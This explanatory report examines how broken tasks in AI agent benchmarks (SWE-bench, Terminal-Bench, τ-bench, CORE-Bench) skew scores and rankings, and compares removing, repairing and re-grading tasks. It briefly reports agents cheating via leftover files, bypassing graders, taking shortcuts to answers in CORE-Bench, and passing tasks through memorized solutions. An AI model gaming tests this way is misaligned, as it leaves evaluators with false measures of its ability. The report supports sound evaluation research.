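# How Removing Flawed Tasks Changes AI Agent Scores, Rankings and Score Ceilings

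## What an agent benchmark task is and how it can be wrong

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps using tools, such as a command-line shell, a web browser or a programming interface (API). A program called the scaffold, or harness, gives the model those tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop. When the agent stops, software marks its work as a pass or a fail. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

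AI companies print these percentages in release announcements, and OpenAI, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), described using one such benchmark to track whether its models are gaining a risky degree of autonomy. Both uses assume that an agent that fails a task did the job badly and one that passes did it well, which is false for many tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an automated auditor over 168 benchmarks, some for agents and some for plain question answering, and it flagged major faults in about a quarter of the tasks. When people find such faults, they delete the tasks, fix them or regrade the agents' earlier work, and the scores change.

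### The parts of a task

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam. The instruction describes the job in ordinary language. The environment is usually a container, a sealed and reproducible copy of a computer system with software and files already in place, and it comes with limits on time, memory and processors. The grader is the code, tests or judging model that decides whether an attempt passes. It runs after the agent has finished, and the agent does not normally see it. The task also includes a reference solution, which the benchmark's makers believe to be correct.

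Benchmark makers run the reference solution through the grader to confirm that at least one correct answer passes. This check cannot show whether the grader accepts other correct answers or rejects wrong ones.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for software engineering, from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a feature writes a post called an issue, and a developer may answer with a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. For each task, the changes to test files in a pull request became the tests, and the remaining changes became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution.

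One example is the task sphinx-8713, which comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from Python code. In the issue, a user reports that a Sphinx extension formats the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when a setting called `napoleon_use_param` is on. The user includes the code they suspect and examples that reproduce the error. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The gold patch changes one function so that it checks the setting first, then handles the section the way Sphinx already handles ordinary parameters.

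To grade an attempt, a script resets the code to its state before the fix, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs two lists of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the new code has not broken something else.

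The attempt passes only if every test on both lists passes. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained, found the right function in sphinx-8713 but rewrote it as though the setting were always on. One test generates documentation with the setting off and checks the resulting text, so the patch rightly failed.

The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. One unfair test among the 52 is enough to fail a correct patch, and a wrong patch can pass if the fail-to-pass test does not cover the error.

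### The benchmarks

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues assembled it largely by script, starting from about 90,000 pull requests.

SWE-bench Verified is a checked subset of SWE-bench. To make it, OpenAI had three software developers review each of 1,699 tasks, discarded any task in which at least one developer saw a serious fault, and kept 500 of the rest. Agents scored much higher on this subset than on the full set.

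SWE-bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor from Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and leaves out small fixes, so the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and kept the others private, including 276 based on code bought from start-ups.

Terminal-Bench 2 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line, such as compiling an old graphics program or setting up a web server. Merrill and Shaw (2025) presented it in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* as a harder and better-checked replacement for the first version. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

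*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer with a scripted request, and the agent has a company policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. The grader compares the final database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for required information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent asks.

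*WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks, which run on self-contained copies of common kinds of websites filled with data from real ones. Changes to the live web therefore cannot affect the results.

OSWorld gives the agent a full desktop operating system in a virtual machine. The agent works in ordinary applications by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A script then inspects the files and settings the agent leaves behind.

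### Where a fault can sit

Wang and colleagues sort faults into three places: the instruction, the environment and the grader.

A faulty instruction leaves out something the agent needs to know. In the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether this is a mistake. The developers decided to retire the argument, and the test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. In contrast, in a task OpenAI chose as a good example, a user reports that the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashes a function, and the test runs the function on that same expression.

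A task's environment can have faults unrelated to the job itself. The first Terminal-Bench included a task called download-youtube, and Merrill and Shaw explain that a solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Other tasks had too little memory. In caffe-cifar-10, which involves building a machine-learning library, the build could use more processor cores than the memory limit allowed for and run out of memory.

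A grader can be at fault by checking too much, too little or the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of checking too much, the task sympy-18199. The original pull request fixed three separate problems in one mathematical function. The task's instruction describes only the third, but the tests cover all three, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly can still fail.

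### False rejection and false acceptance

A fault in any part of a task can cause the grader to fail a correct attempt (a false rejection) or pass an incorrect or incomplete one (a false acceptance).

The clearest false rejection comes from pylint-4551, another SWE-bench task. Pylint is a code checker for Python that includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the annotations that record what kind of value a variable holds, and asks to see `a : String` in the output. The developer who solved this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name in their opening lines, but the name doesn't appear in the issue.

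Suppose an agent makes pyreverse show type hints correctly but gives its helper a different name, or doesn't write one. Python stops with an import error before running any test in that file, and the attempt fails. An agent can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it from training data that included the original code. A task is unpassable if no correct attempt can pass it without such guessing or remembering.

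Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem. Because function names are arbitrary, they meant to exclude tasks whose tests call newly created functions, and they dropped any task whose tests produced import errors on the old code. But pylint-4551 got past that filter, and later past OpenAI's human reviewers into SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor flagged it without being given OpenAI's write-up. Reviewers can easily miss a fault like this one because the issue and tests are well written and the gold patch passes. They would notice it only by imagining a different correct solution.

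False acceptance is harder to notice because nobody complains about a pass. In some τ-bench airline tasks, the customer requests something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a trivial agent that returned empty responses. It also left the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues had themselves warned that an agent might pass without succeeding at the task. For example, it could issue a refund without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would still be correct.

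An environment can also cause false acceptance. In Terminal-Bench's overfull-hbox task, a faulty build left the grader without the correct data to compare against, so it passed work that the repaired grader rejects.

A broken task is one whose instruction, environment or grader is wrong enough to make its result misleading. How wrong it must be is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues reserve their top severity grade for faults that make a task unsolvable, and use a lower grade for those that an agent with enough expertise can work around. In 2024, OpenAI excluded a task if any one of three reviewers rated it in the upper half of a four-step scale, a rule that OpenAI called probably overzealous. Two careful audits of the same benchmark can therefore report quite different numbers of broken tasks.

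### Removing, repairing and re-grading

Task verification means checking tasks, whether by people, programs or AI, and then handling the broken ones. There are three ways to handle them, and they give different scores.

Removing flawed tasks is the simplest fix. SWE-bench Verified was made this way, and the tasks that survive such a check form a verified subset. Evaluators also leave out tasks without changing the benchmark's name, so scores under one name can cover different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. The page also reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489.

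Repair keeps the task and changes the faulty part, after which agents have to try it again. Often either the instruction or the tests could be changed. For pylint-4551, a maintainer could add the name `get_annotation` to the instruction, or rewrite the tests to check only what pyreverse prints. Deng and colleagues changed the instruction in SWE-bench Pro, listing the class and function names that the tests use whenever these matter. The Chinese company Z.ai did the same in its own corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the official repair, more often loosened the test. They argue that stating what the grader checks gives away part of the solution, while a looser grader leaves the task as hard as its author intended. Their approach seems better where it is practical, but it takes more work because someone has to write a test that accepts correct solutions nobody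 has thought of yet.

Re-grading runs a corrected grader over agents' saved attempts, so no agent has to run again, but it can fix only faults in the grader. It can't help if an attempt ran out of memory before finishing, or if an agent misread a vague instruction and did the wrong task. Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect this distinction. A change to the first number means that the tasks, instructions or environments have changed and agents must run again. A change to the second means that only the graders have changed and re-grading is enough. A change to the third marks smaller corrections that leave old results valid. The most recent release removed 8 tasks and fixed 19, so it was numbered 4.0.

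Removing flawed tasks, repairing them and re-grading old attempts can each give a different score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which reject every correct attempt, and an agent passes 63 of the other 90. Its published score is 63%. Removing the ten tasks raises the score to 63 out of 90, or 70%. If the ten are repaired and the agent tries them again, it might pass only four because they happen to be hard, which gives 67%. If the old attempts are re-graded instead, two of the ten might turn out to be correct, which gives 65%.

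The assumption that faulty tasks are harder than average is realistic for at least one benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, of which 19 were labeled "hard" and only two "easy". Deleting those 28 tasks would have removed much of the benchmark's difficulty along with the faults.

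## How broken tasks change a score

Broken tasks can push an agent's score up or down, and one benchmark can contain both kinds of fault at once. Four quantities determine how far the published score ends up from the truth:

- c is the agent's true success rate, the share of tasks on which it does the job correctly, whatever the grader decides.
- a is the share of tasks that are unpassable.
- w is the share of tasks with weak graders, which accept some wrong work.
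- g is the chance that a weak grader accepts a wrong attempt.

The measured score S is then:

S = (1 − a)c + w(1 − c)g

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that no task is both unpassable and weakly graded, and that the agent is equally good at every kind of task. The unpassable tasks add nothing to the score. The soundly graded tasks make up a share 1 − a − w of the benchmark, and the agent passes them exactly when it is right, which adds (1 − a − w)c. Correct attempts on the weakly graded tasks also pass, which adds wc. Wrong attempts on those tasks make up a share w(1 − c) of the benchmark, and a fraction g of them pass, which adds w(1 − c)g. The score is therefore (1 − a)c + w(1 − c)g, where the first term comes from correct attempts and the second from wrong attempts that pass.

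A hypothetical benchmark has 200 tasks, of which 20 are unpassable, 60 have weak graders and 120 are sound. The weak graders accept half of all wrong attempts, so a = 0.1, w = 0.3 and g = 0.5. An agent with a true success rate of 30% passes 36 of the sound tasks. On the weakly graded tasks, it gets 18 right and 42 wrong, and 21 of the wrong attempts pass. Its total is 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, which is 7.5 points above its true rate. The formula gives the same answer: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.375.

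Statisticians have long used this relation for imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 worked out how to estimate the true frequency of a condition from such a test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied that method to language models that grade other models' answers. Running an agent more times makes S vary less but does not bring it closer to c.

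### When the two errors cancel

The same 200 tasks give very different errors for agents of different ability:

| True success rate | Correct attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 21 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 18 | 3 | 82.5% |

The agent in the middle row gets the correct score even though the graders misjudged 24 of its 200 attempts, because the errors cancel out. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that the tasks are sound. Real graders' errors can also partly cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the measured rate was off by only four points.

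Overall accuracy can also hide the direction of the errors. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), two grading programs had overall accuracy too close to tell apart, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more items than the other on each run through one benchmark.

To find out whether a grader's errors raise or lower a score, people can check a sample of its passes and a sample of its failures separately. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents that use online tools, had people review all 750 results of one model. The reviewers agreed with 74% of the grader's verdicts overall but with about 95% of its passes. Most of the grader's errors were therefore correct results marked as failures, so the model's score is probably too low.

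### Why the error changes direction as agents improve

Unpassable tasks lower an agent's score by ac, which grows as the agent improves. Weak graders raise the score by w(1 − c)g, which shrinks as the agent improves because it makes fewer wrong attempts. The two effects cancel when c = wg/(a + wg), which is 60% in the example. Lee and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The judge's scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above that.

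Repairing every task in the example would lower the weakest agent's score from 37.5% to 30% and raise the strongest agent's from 82.5% to 90%. So the likely effect of full verification changes as agents improve. This could matter for SWE-bench Pro, where the best published score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its audit found tests that were too strict and, in a smaller share of tasks, tests that checked too little.

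Faults also narrow the gaps between agents' scores. The strongest and weakest agents in the table have true scores 60 points apart, but their benchmark scores are 45 points apart. The agents stay in the same order, because two agents can swap places only if the errors affect them differently.

If g is zero, the formula reduces to S = (1 − a)c, and even a perfect agent scores only 1 − a, or 90% in the example. Weak graders can bring an imperfect agent closer to this limit, but they don't raise it, because a perfect agent makes no wrong attempts for them to accept.

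Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true success rate: c = (S − wg)/(1 − a − wg). But people have to estimate those rates by checking attempts by hand, and small samples give poor estimates. For a raw score of 30% from the judge just described, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 hand-checked answers to narrow the true rate to a range of less than ten points. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a smaller check. For one catalogue it had only three examples of one of the two kinds, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

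### What happens when tasks are removed

Removing tasks needs no estimate of the error rates, but it has a simple arithmetic of its own. Suppose an evaluator removes a share q of the tasks, and the agent had passed a fraction r of them. The agent loses qr from its passes, and a share 1 − q of the tasks remains, so the new score is:

S' = (S − qr)/(1 − q)

Removing a fraction q of a benchmark's tasks changes an agent's score by S' − S = q(S − r)/(1 − q), where S is its score on the full benchmark, S' is its score after the removal, and r is its score on the removed tasks. The score therefore rises if the agent did worse on the removed tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, and falls if it did better. This is true whether or not the removed tasks were broken.

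The agent that passed 120 of the 200 tasks scored 60%, which was also its true level. Removing the 20 unpassable tasks, where r is zero, raises its score to 120 out of 180, or 66.7%. The agent passed 48 of the 60 weakly graded tasks, 36 rightly and 12 wrongly, so r is 80%, and removing only those tasks lowers its score to 72 out of 140, or 51.4%. Removing both groups returns the score to 60%.

So a partial clean-up can make an accurate score less accurate, and this is a real risk because some audits look mainly at failures. For its 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. An audit like this finds false rejections but is poorly suited to finding false acceptances. Removing almost any group of those tasks would also raise o3's score, even if the tasks were sound, because o3 did poorly on them.

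Wang and colleagues checked for a similar bias in their automated auditor, which could read the records of agents' attempts and might simply have flagged the tasks they failed. The auditor also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed, sometimes more than a version that hadn't seen the attempts. This is reassuring, but the flagged tasks were still much harder for agents than the rest. When Wang and colleagues removed them from SWE-bench Verified, the top entry's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. Those figures fit the removal of about 100 tasks, roughly a third of which the agent had passed.

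Removing a small share of tasks cannot change a score much. Even in the worst case, where an agent fails all 16 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI skips and passes every other task, leaving out those 16 would raise its score from 96.8% to 100%.

### A fairer set of tasks or an easier one

A higher score after tasks are removed may mean that the benchmark now measures agents more accurately. It may also mean that the removed tasks were hard, whether or not they were also broken, and that the remaining set is easier. The overall score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

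Suppose a different benchmark has 100 short tasks and 100 long ones, and an agent passes 80 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones, or 60% overall. If an auditor deletes 40 sound long tasks, 16 of which the agent had passed, the agent's score rises to 65%. If the auditor instead deletes ten unpassable tasks from each group, the score rises to 66.7%. The overall scores are similar, but only the second deletion changes the pass rates within each group, from 80% to 89% on short tasks and from 40% to 44% on long ones.

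OpenAI made this comparison when it released SWE-bench Verified. The best result for its model GPT-4o was 33.2% on the new subset, against 16% on the full benchmark. The reviewers also judged the subset easier, estimating that about 22% of the original tasks would take a developer an hour or more, compared with 9% of the subset. But pass rates also rose within groups of tasks that the reviewers had rated equally difficult. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset designed to be easier, the rates within each group had stayed about the same.

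This is good evidence that removing faults raised the score, but it leaves some doubt. The rise was clearest in the two easiest groups, which contain most of the tasks. The groups are also broad, so the tasks left out may have been the harder ones within each group. Those tasks were not all impossible, since GPT-4o's two scores imply that it passed about 200 of the 1,794 tasks outside the subset, or 11%.

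Repairing flawed tasks gives a better comparison than removing them because the list of tasks stays the same. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2 before and after repairing it. Based on a line fitted to their results, an agent that scored 75% on the old version would score about 80% on the new one. Removal had a larger effect on the same benchmark. When Wang and colleagues dropped every task they had flagged, ten of the fifteen leading entries gained more than ten points. The two teams flagged partly different tasks and used different agents, but one would expect removal to raise scores more if it also takes away some difficulty. Repair is still an imperfect comparison, since clearer instructions can also make a task easier.

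Auditors can try to separate hard tasks from broken ones before removing any. Wang and colleagues told their auditor to imagine giving only the instruction to five experienced developers, and to ask whether most of them could reliably produce work that the tests accept. A task that is clear but very difficult counts as sound. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major faults the auditor reported in SWE-bench Verified. Across a wider sample of 12 benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73%, so removing tasks based on these flags alone may also remove some sound ones.

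Treating every unsolved task as broken would be a much cruder rule. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied 639 tasks from the production of Terminal-Bench 3, of which 125 had no honest pass. They ruled out 26 of those:

- 14 had a reference solution that failed its own grader.
- 8 failed mostly because of problems with the infrastructure.
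- 4 could be passed only by getting around the grader.

Of the 125 tasks examined, 26 were ruled out, 21 lacked enough evidence for a decision, and 78 were probably hard and fair. That last label is tentative because 53 of the 78 had only one recorded run of the reference solution. If an agent passed 40% of the 639 tasks but none of these 125, deleting all 125 would raise its score to 49.7%, while deleting only the 47 ruled-out or undecided tasks would raise it to 43.2%.

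### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that an agent is equally good at sound and broken tasks. But the repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 were mostly hard, so a weak agent would have failed most of them even with fair graders, and repairing them raises its score only slightly. Some repairs also made graders stricter. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs, the two agents that had scored below 40% did worse on the repaired version.

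The error rates a and g also vary from agent to agent. A task with too short a time limit may be impossible for a slow agent but fair for a fast one. Buchanan and colleagues found that running out of time ended 68% of failed attempts with the scaffold Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of a 20-point gap between two scaffolds, both running GPT-5.4, disappeared.

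The airline tasks in τ-bench show that g can vary between agents. An agent that never succeeds should score wg, which was 38% for Zhu and colleagues' empty-response agent. If g were the same for every agent, none could score below 38%, yet an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Unlike doing nothing, a serious but mistaken attempt can fail by changing the database.

Finally, an agent can sometimes pass a task that seems unpassable by guessing or remembering what the grader requires. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that some tests in that benchmark require the exact class names the original developers chose. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled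 that Django, a web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so a model that has memorized their answers can score above 1 − a. Removing such tasks also raises that model's score less than it raises the score of an equally skilled model that never saw the answers.

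## Scores that rise when faulty tasks are removed or repaired

When OpenAI cut SWE-bench down to SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%, both with the open-source Agentless scaffold. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once on the new subset and had also helped move grading into containers, so a small part of the rise may not be due to the change in tasks.

A team of 93 developers found vague issue descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks they reviewed, and tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. Counting other faults, 68.3% of the reviewed tasks failed the screening. About 540 tasks passed. From these, OpenAI took as many of the long ones as it could and chose the rest at random.

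### How many tasks a rise requires

When an evaluator removes a share q of a benchmark's tasks, a score S rises most if the agent had failed all of them, and it then becomes S/(1 − q). A rise from S to S' therefore requires:

q ≥ 1 − S/S'

For GPT-4o the minimum is 1 − 16/33.2, or 52%. OpenAI removed 78%.

Many of the tasks OpenAI removed were probably sound. Any one of three reviewers could reject a task, so if each wrongly rejected 15% of sound tasks, independently of the others, 39% of the sound tasks would be removed. Only 12% of tasks that would have taken a developer an hour or more ended up in the subset, while about 37% of the shorter ones passed the screen. Long tasks may well have more faults, but the subset still excludes most of the hardest tasks.

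GPT-4o's pass rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't explain the whole gain. The 33.2% is probably a fair score on those 500 tasks, but it probably overestimates what GPT-4o would have scored on all 2,294 with every fault repaired.

### An agent that audits benchmarks

Wang and colleagues replaced the human reviewers with AI agents, which cost an average of about 60 cents a task. Their program, Auto Benchmark Audit, works in two steps.

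An evidence collector receives the benchmark's name and web address. It downloads the code and data, works out what counts as one task, and writes and runs a script that records where each task's instruction, reference solution, tests and environment files are. Every benchmark then has the same format, so the auditing prompt does not need rewriting for each one.

An auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, then reads the files for one task at a time, using a fresh session for each. For every fault it reports, it must cite the file that shows the fault, explain what failure would result and suggest a fix. It can also report no faults.

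The auditor grades each fault as minor (1), which an expert can work around, or major (2), which makes the task unsolvable. A minor fault can still make a correct attempt fail, because some developers would choose a reasonable interpretation of the task that the tests reject.

In static mode, the auditor sees only the task's own files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts, including their commands and the test output, which can expose faults that appear only at run time. Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both ways. Trajectory mode raised the share of tasks found to have a major fault by about 8.5 percentage points. But the two modes often disagreed, and on average static mode found a major fault in only 53% of the tasks where trajectory mode found one.

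The survey of 168 benchmarks used static mode. It covered 34,285 tasks and found a major fault in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Benchmarks of safety and medical knowledge pushed the average up, with major faults in about 42% of tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 20.6% for agentic and tool-use benchmarks. It also varied a great deal among the benchmarks this report follows:

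| Benchmark | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4%) | 36 (7%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 85 (12%) | 142 (19%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 (6%) | 19 (21%) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 60 (16%) | 75 (20%) |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 114 | 0 | 5 (4%) |

### How often the auditor is right

Wang and colleagues tested the auditor against faults that other people had found independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed a pull request that changed 22 tasks. Four tasks needed only housekeeping, such as extra memory, and the other 18 contained 21 separate faults. In trajectory mode, the auditor identified 14 of the 21 faults and came close on three more, a recall of 67%, or 81% if the near misses are counted. One fault it missed was in the task fix-git, where leftover files let an agent cheat.

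The auditor also reported faults in 11 tasks that the pull request did not change. Reviewers examined the seven tasks with major faults and fully agreed with 8 of the 11 findings in those tasks. On two scientific benchmarks whose faults another team had listed, the auditor's strict recall was 62.5% and 83%.

It is less reliable on minor faults. In static mode, human reviewers fully agreed with 63% of the minor faults they sampled, compared with 73% of the major ones. For trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, they checked only major faults.

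Both the auditor and the maintainers caught a fault in Terminal-Bench's install-windows-3.11 task. The agent has to run Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that emulates a computer, and set up QEMU so that other programs can send it key presses. QEMU can receive these through a network port or through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file and can be almost anywhere on the disk. The test sends its key presses to a socket at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, but the instruction mentions neither a socket nor that path. An agent that opens a network port has done what the instruction asks and still fails. Wang and colleagues suggest either stating the path or making the test look for whichever connection the agent opened.

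### The re-scored leaderboards

For five benchmarks, public records show which tasks each agent passed, so Wang and colleagues could drop the tasks flagged in trajectory mode and recalculate the scores without rerunning any agent. Removing all flagged tasks raised the average score by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The largest average rise, about 12.8 points, was on DABstep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions.

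The choice between removing all flagged tasks and removing only those with major faults matters a great deal. These are six of the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, with each entry's rank in brackets:

| Entry | Original score | Major faults removed | All flagged tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1) | 84.1% (1) | 90.8% (1) |
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% (3) | 83.6% (3) | 90.3% (3) |
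| live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% (4) | 82.3% (4) | 88.3% (6) |
| EPAM AI/Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5) | 81.3% (7) | 87.5% (13) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11) | 79.7% (15) | 88.3% (4) |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15) | 80.0% (14) | 88.0% (7) |

Warp drops to 15th under one rule and climbs to fourth under the other, although its score rises both times.

Under the minimum-removal rule, the top entry's rise to 90.8% requires removing at least 13% of the tasks, and the last entry's rise to 88.0% requires removing at least 15%. The full filter removed the same tasks for all entries, so the larger minimum applies to every entry, and the filter must have removed at least 75 tasks.

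The scores themselves allow a closer estimate, because each one must be a whole number of passes divided by the number of remaining tasks. The top 15 scores under the major-only rule all fit a set of 464 tasks, which means that 36 had gone. Under the full filter they fit a set of about 400. From these counts, the leading entry had passed about:

- 6 of the 36 tasks with a major fault (17%)
- 27 of the 64 tasks with only minor faults (42%)
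- 363 of the 400 unflagged tasks (91%)

This pattern is expected if the severity scale works. But the entry's six passes on supposedly unsolvable tasks must come from guesses, remembered solutions, lax tests or mistakes by the auditor. More than half of the entry's rise, 6.7 of 11.6 points, comes from removing tasks with only minor faults, which by definition a skilled developer can often pass. The 84.1% figure is the safer estimate of its corrected score.

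Two entries on Terminal-Bench 2 show why agents with equal scores can gain different amounts. SageAgent with GPT-5.3-Codex and ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro both started at 78.4%. Removing all flagged tasks raised SageAgent to 89.2% and moved it from sixth to third, while ForgeCode rose to 85.9% but fell from fifth to twelfth. ForgeCode gained less because it had passed more of the flagged tasks. It may have been better at interpreting vague instructions or had some knowledge of what the tests checked, but the scores don't show which.

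### Repairing tasks instead

Repairing a task can add at most one pass, so repairs cannot raise a score by more than the share of tasks repaired. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 31% of its tasks, but Buchanan and colleagues' fitted line predicts a gain of only about five points for an agent that started at 75%.

An entry on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard started with almost the same score, 75.1%. It rose to 83.3% when they removed only the tasks with major faults and to 87.9% when they removed every flagged task. Repaired tasks keep their difficulty, and some repairs also closed loopholes. In fix-git, for example, the maintainers changed the grader so that the leftover files no longer helped.

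*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger repair, in software engineering, which fixed 391 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passes 99.4% of the remaining 642. The difference between that score and older SWE-bench Pro scores doesn't isolate the effect of the repair, because the new protocol also cuts off agents' internet access and the models are newer. The individual tasks give better evidence of that effect.

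A task from vuls, a security scanner, requires the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner cannot read an application's name, the hidden test expects the folder name without the `.app` ending, such as `Sample` for `Sample.app`. The instruction did not mention this rule, and every configuration failed. After the engineers added it, all five systems they tried passed. Dan and colleagues tracked 27 such instruction repairs. Before the repairs, 18 of the 27 tasks had no passing configuration, and all the frontier systems now pass 15.

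Faults in the grader also lower scores. When an agent edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change, the old grader could not install its tests and recorded a failure. This happened in 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and in none after the repair.

To keep repaired instructions from giving away the solution, Dan and colleagues let their engineers state a behaviour that the tests check but not how the reference solution produces it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to pass the tests using only the new text. Passing is good evidence that the instruction is sufficient, but it does not show that the task is as hard as it would have been with a looser test.

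### Re-grading CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it in Claude Code. The automatic grader marked 35 of the 45 tasks correct, or 77.8%. The benchmark's maintainers then checked the answers by hand, and the score rose to 95.5%, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*.

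The announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains the errors. To allow for random variation, the benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Other questions had more than one valid reading.

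The maintainers accepted the agent's answers on eight affected tasks and removed one task because its dataset had gone offline. That left two failures in 44 tasks, which implies that seven of the eight changed from fail to pass.

Changing the scaffold made a larger difference than correcting the grades. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the maintainers' own scaffold, and 78% in Claude Code before anyone corrected a grade. The corrections account for about 18 points of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is the only leaderboard entry with a hand-checked score. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, has only its automatic score of 62.2%, so part of the gap between them comes from the difference in grading.

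Checking only for correct answers that were marked wrong can only raise a score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined passes as well. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks having both. In the shortcut tasks, an agent could find the answer in existing files, sometimes by counting rows in a table, without reproducing the original paper's results. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

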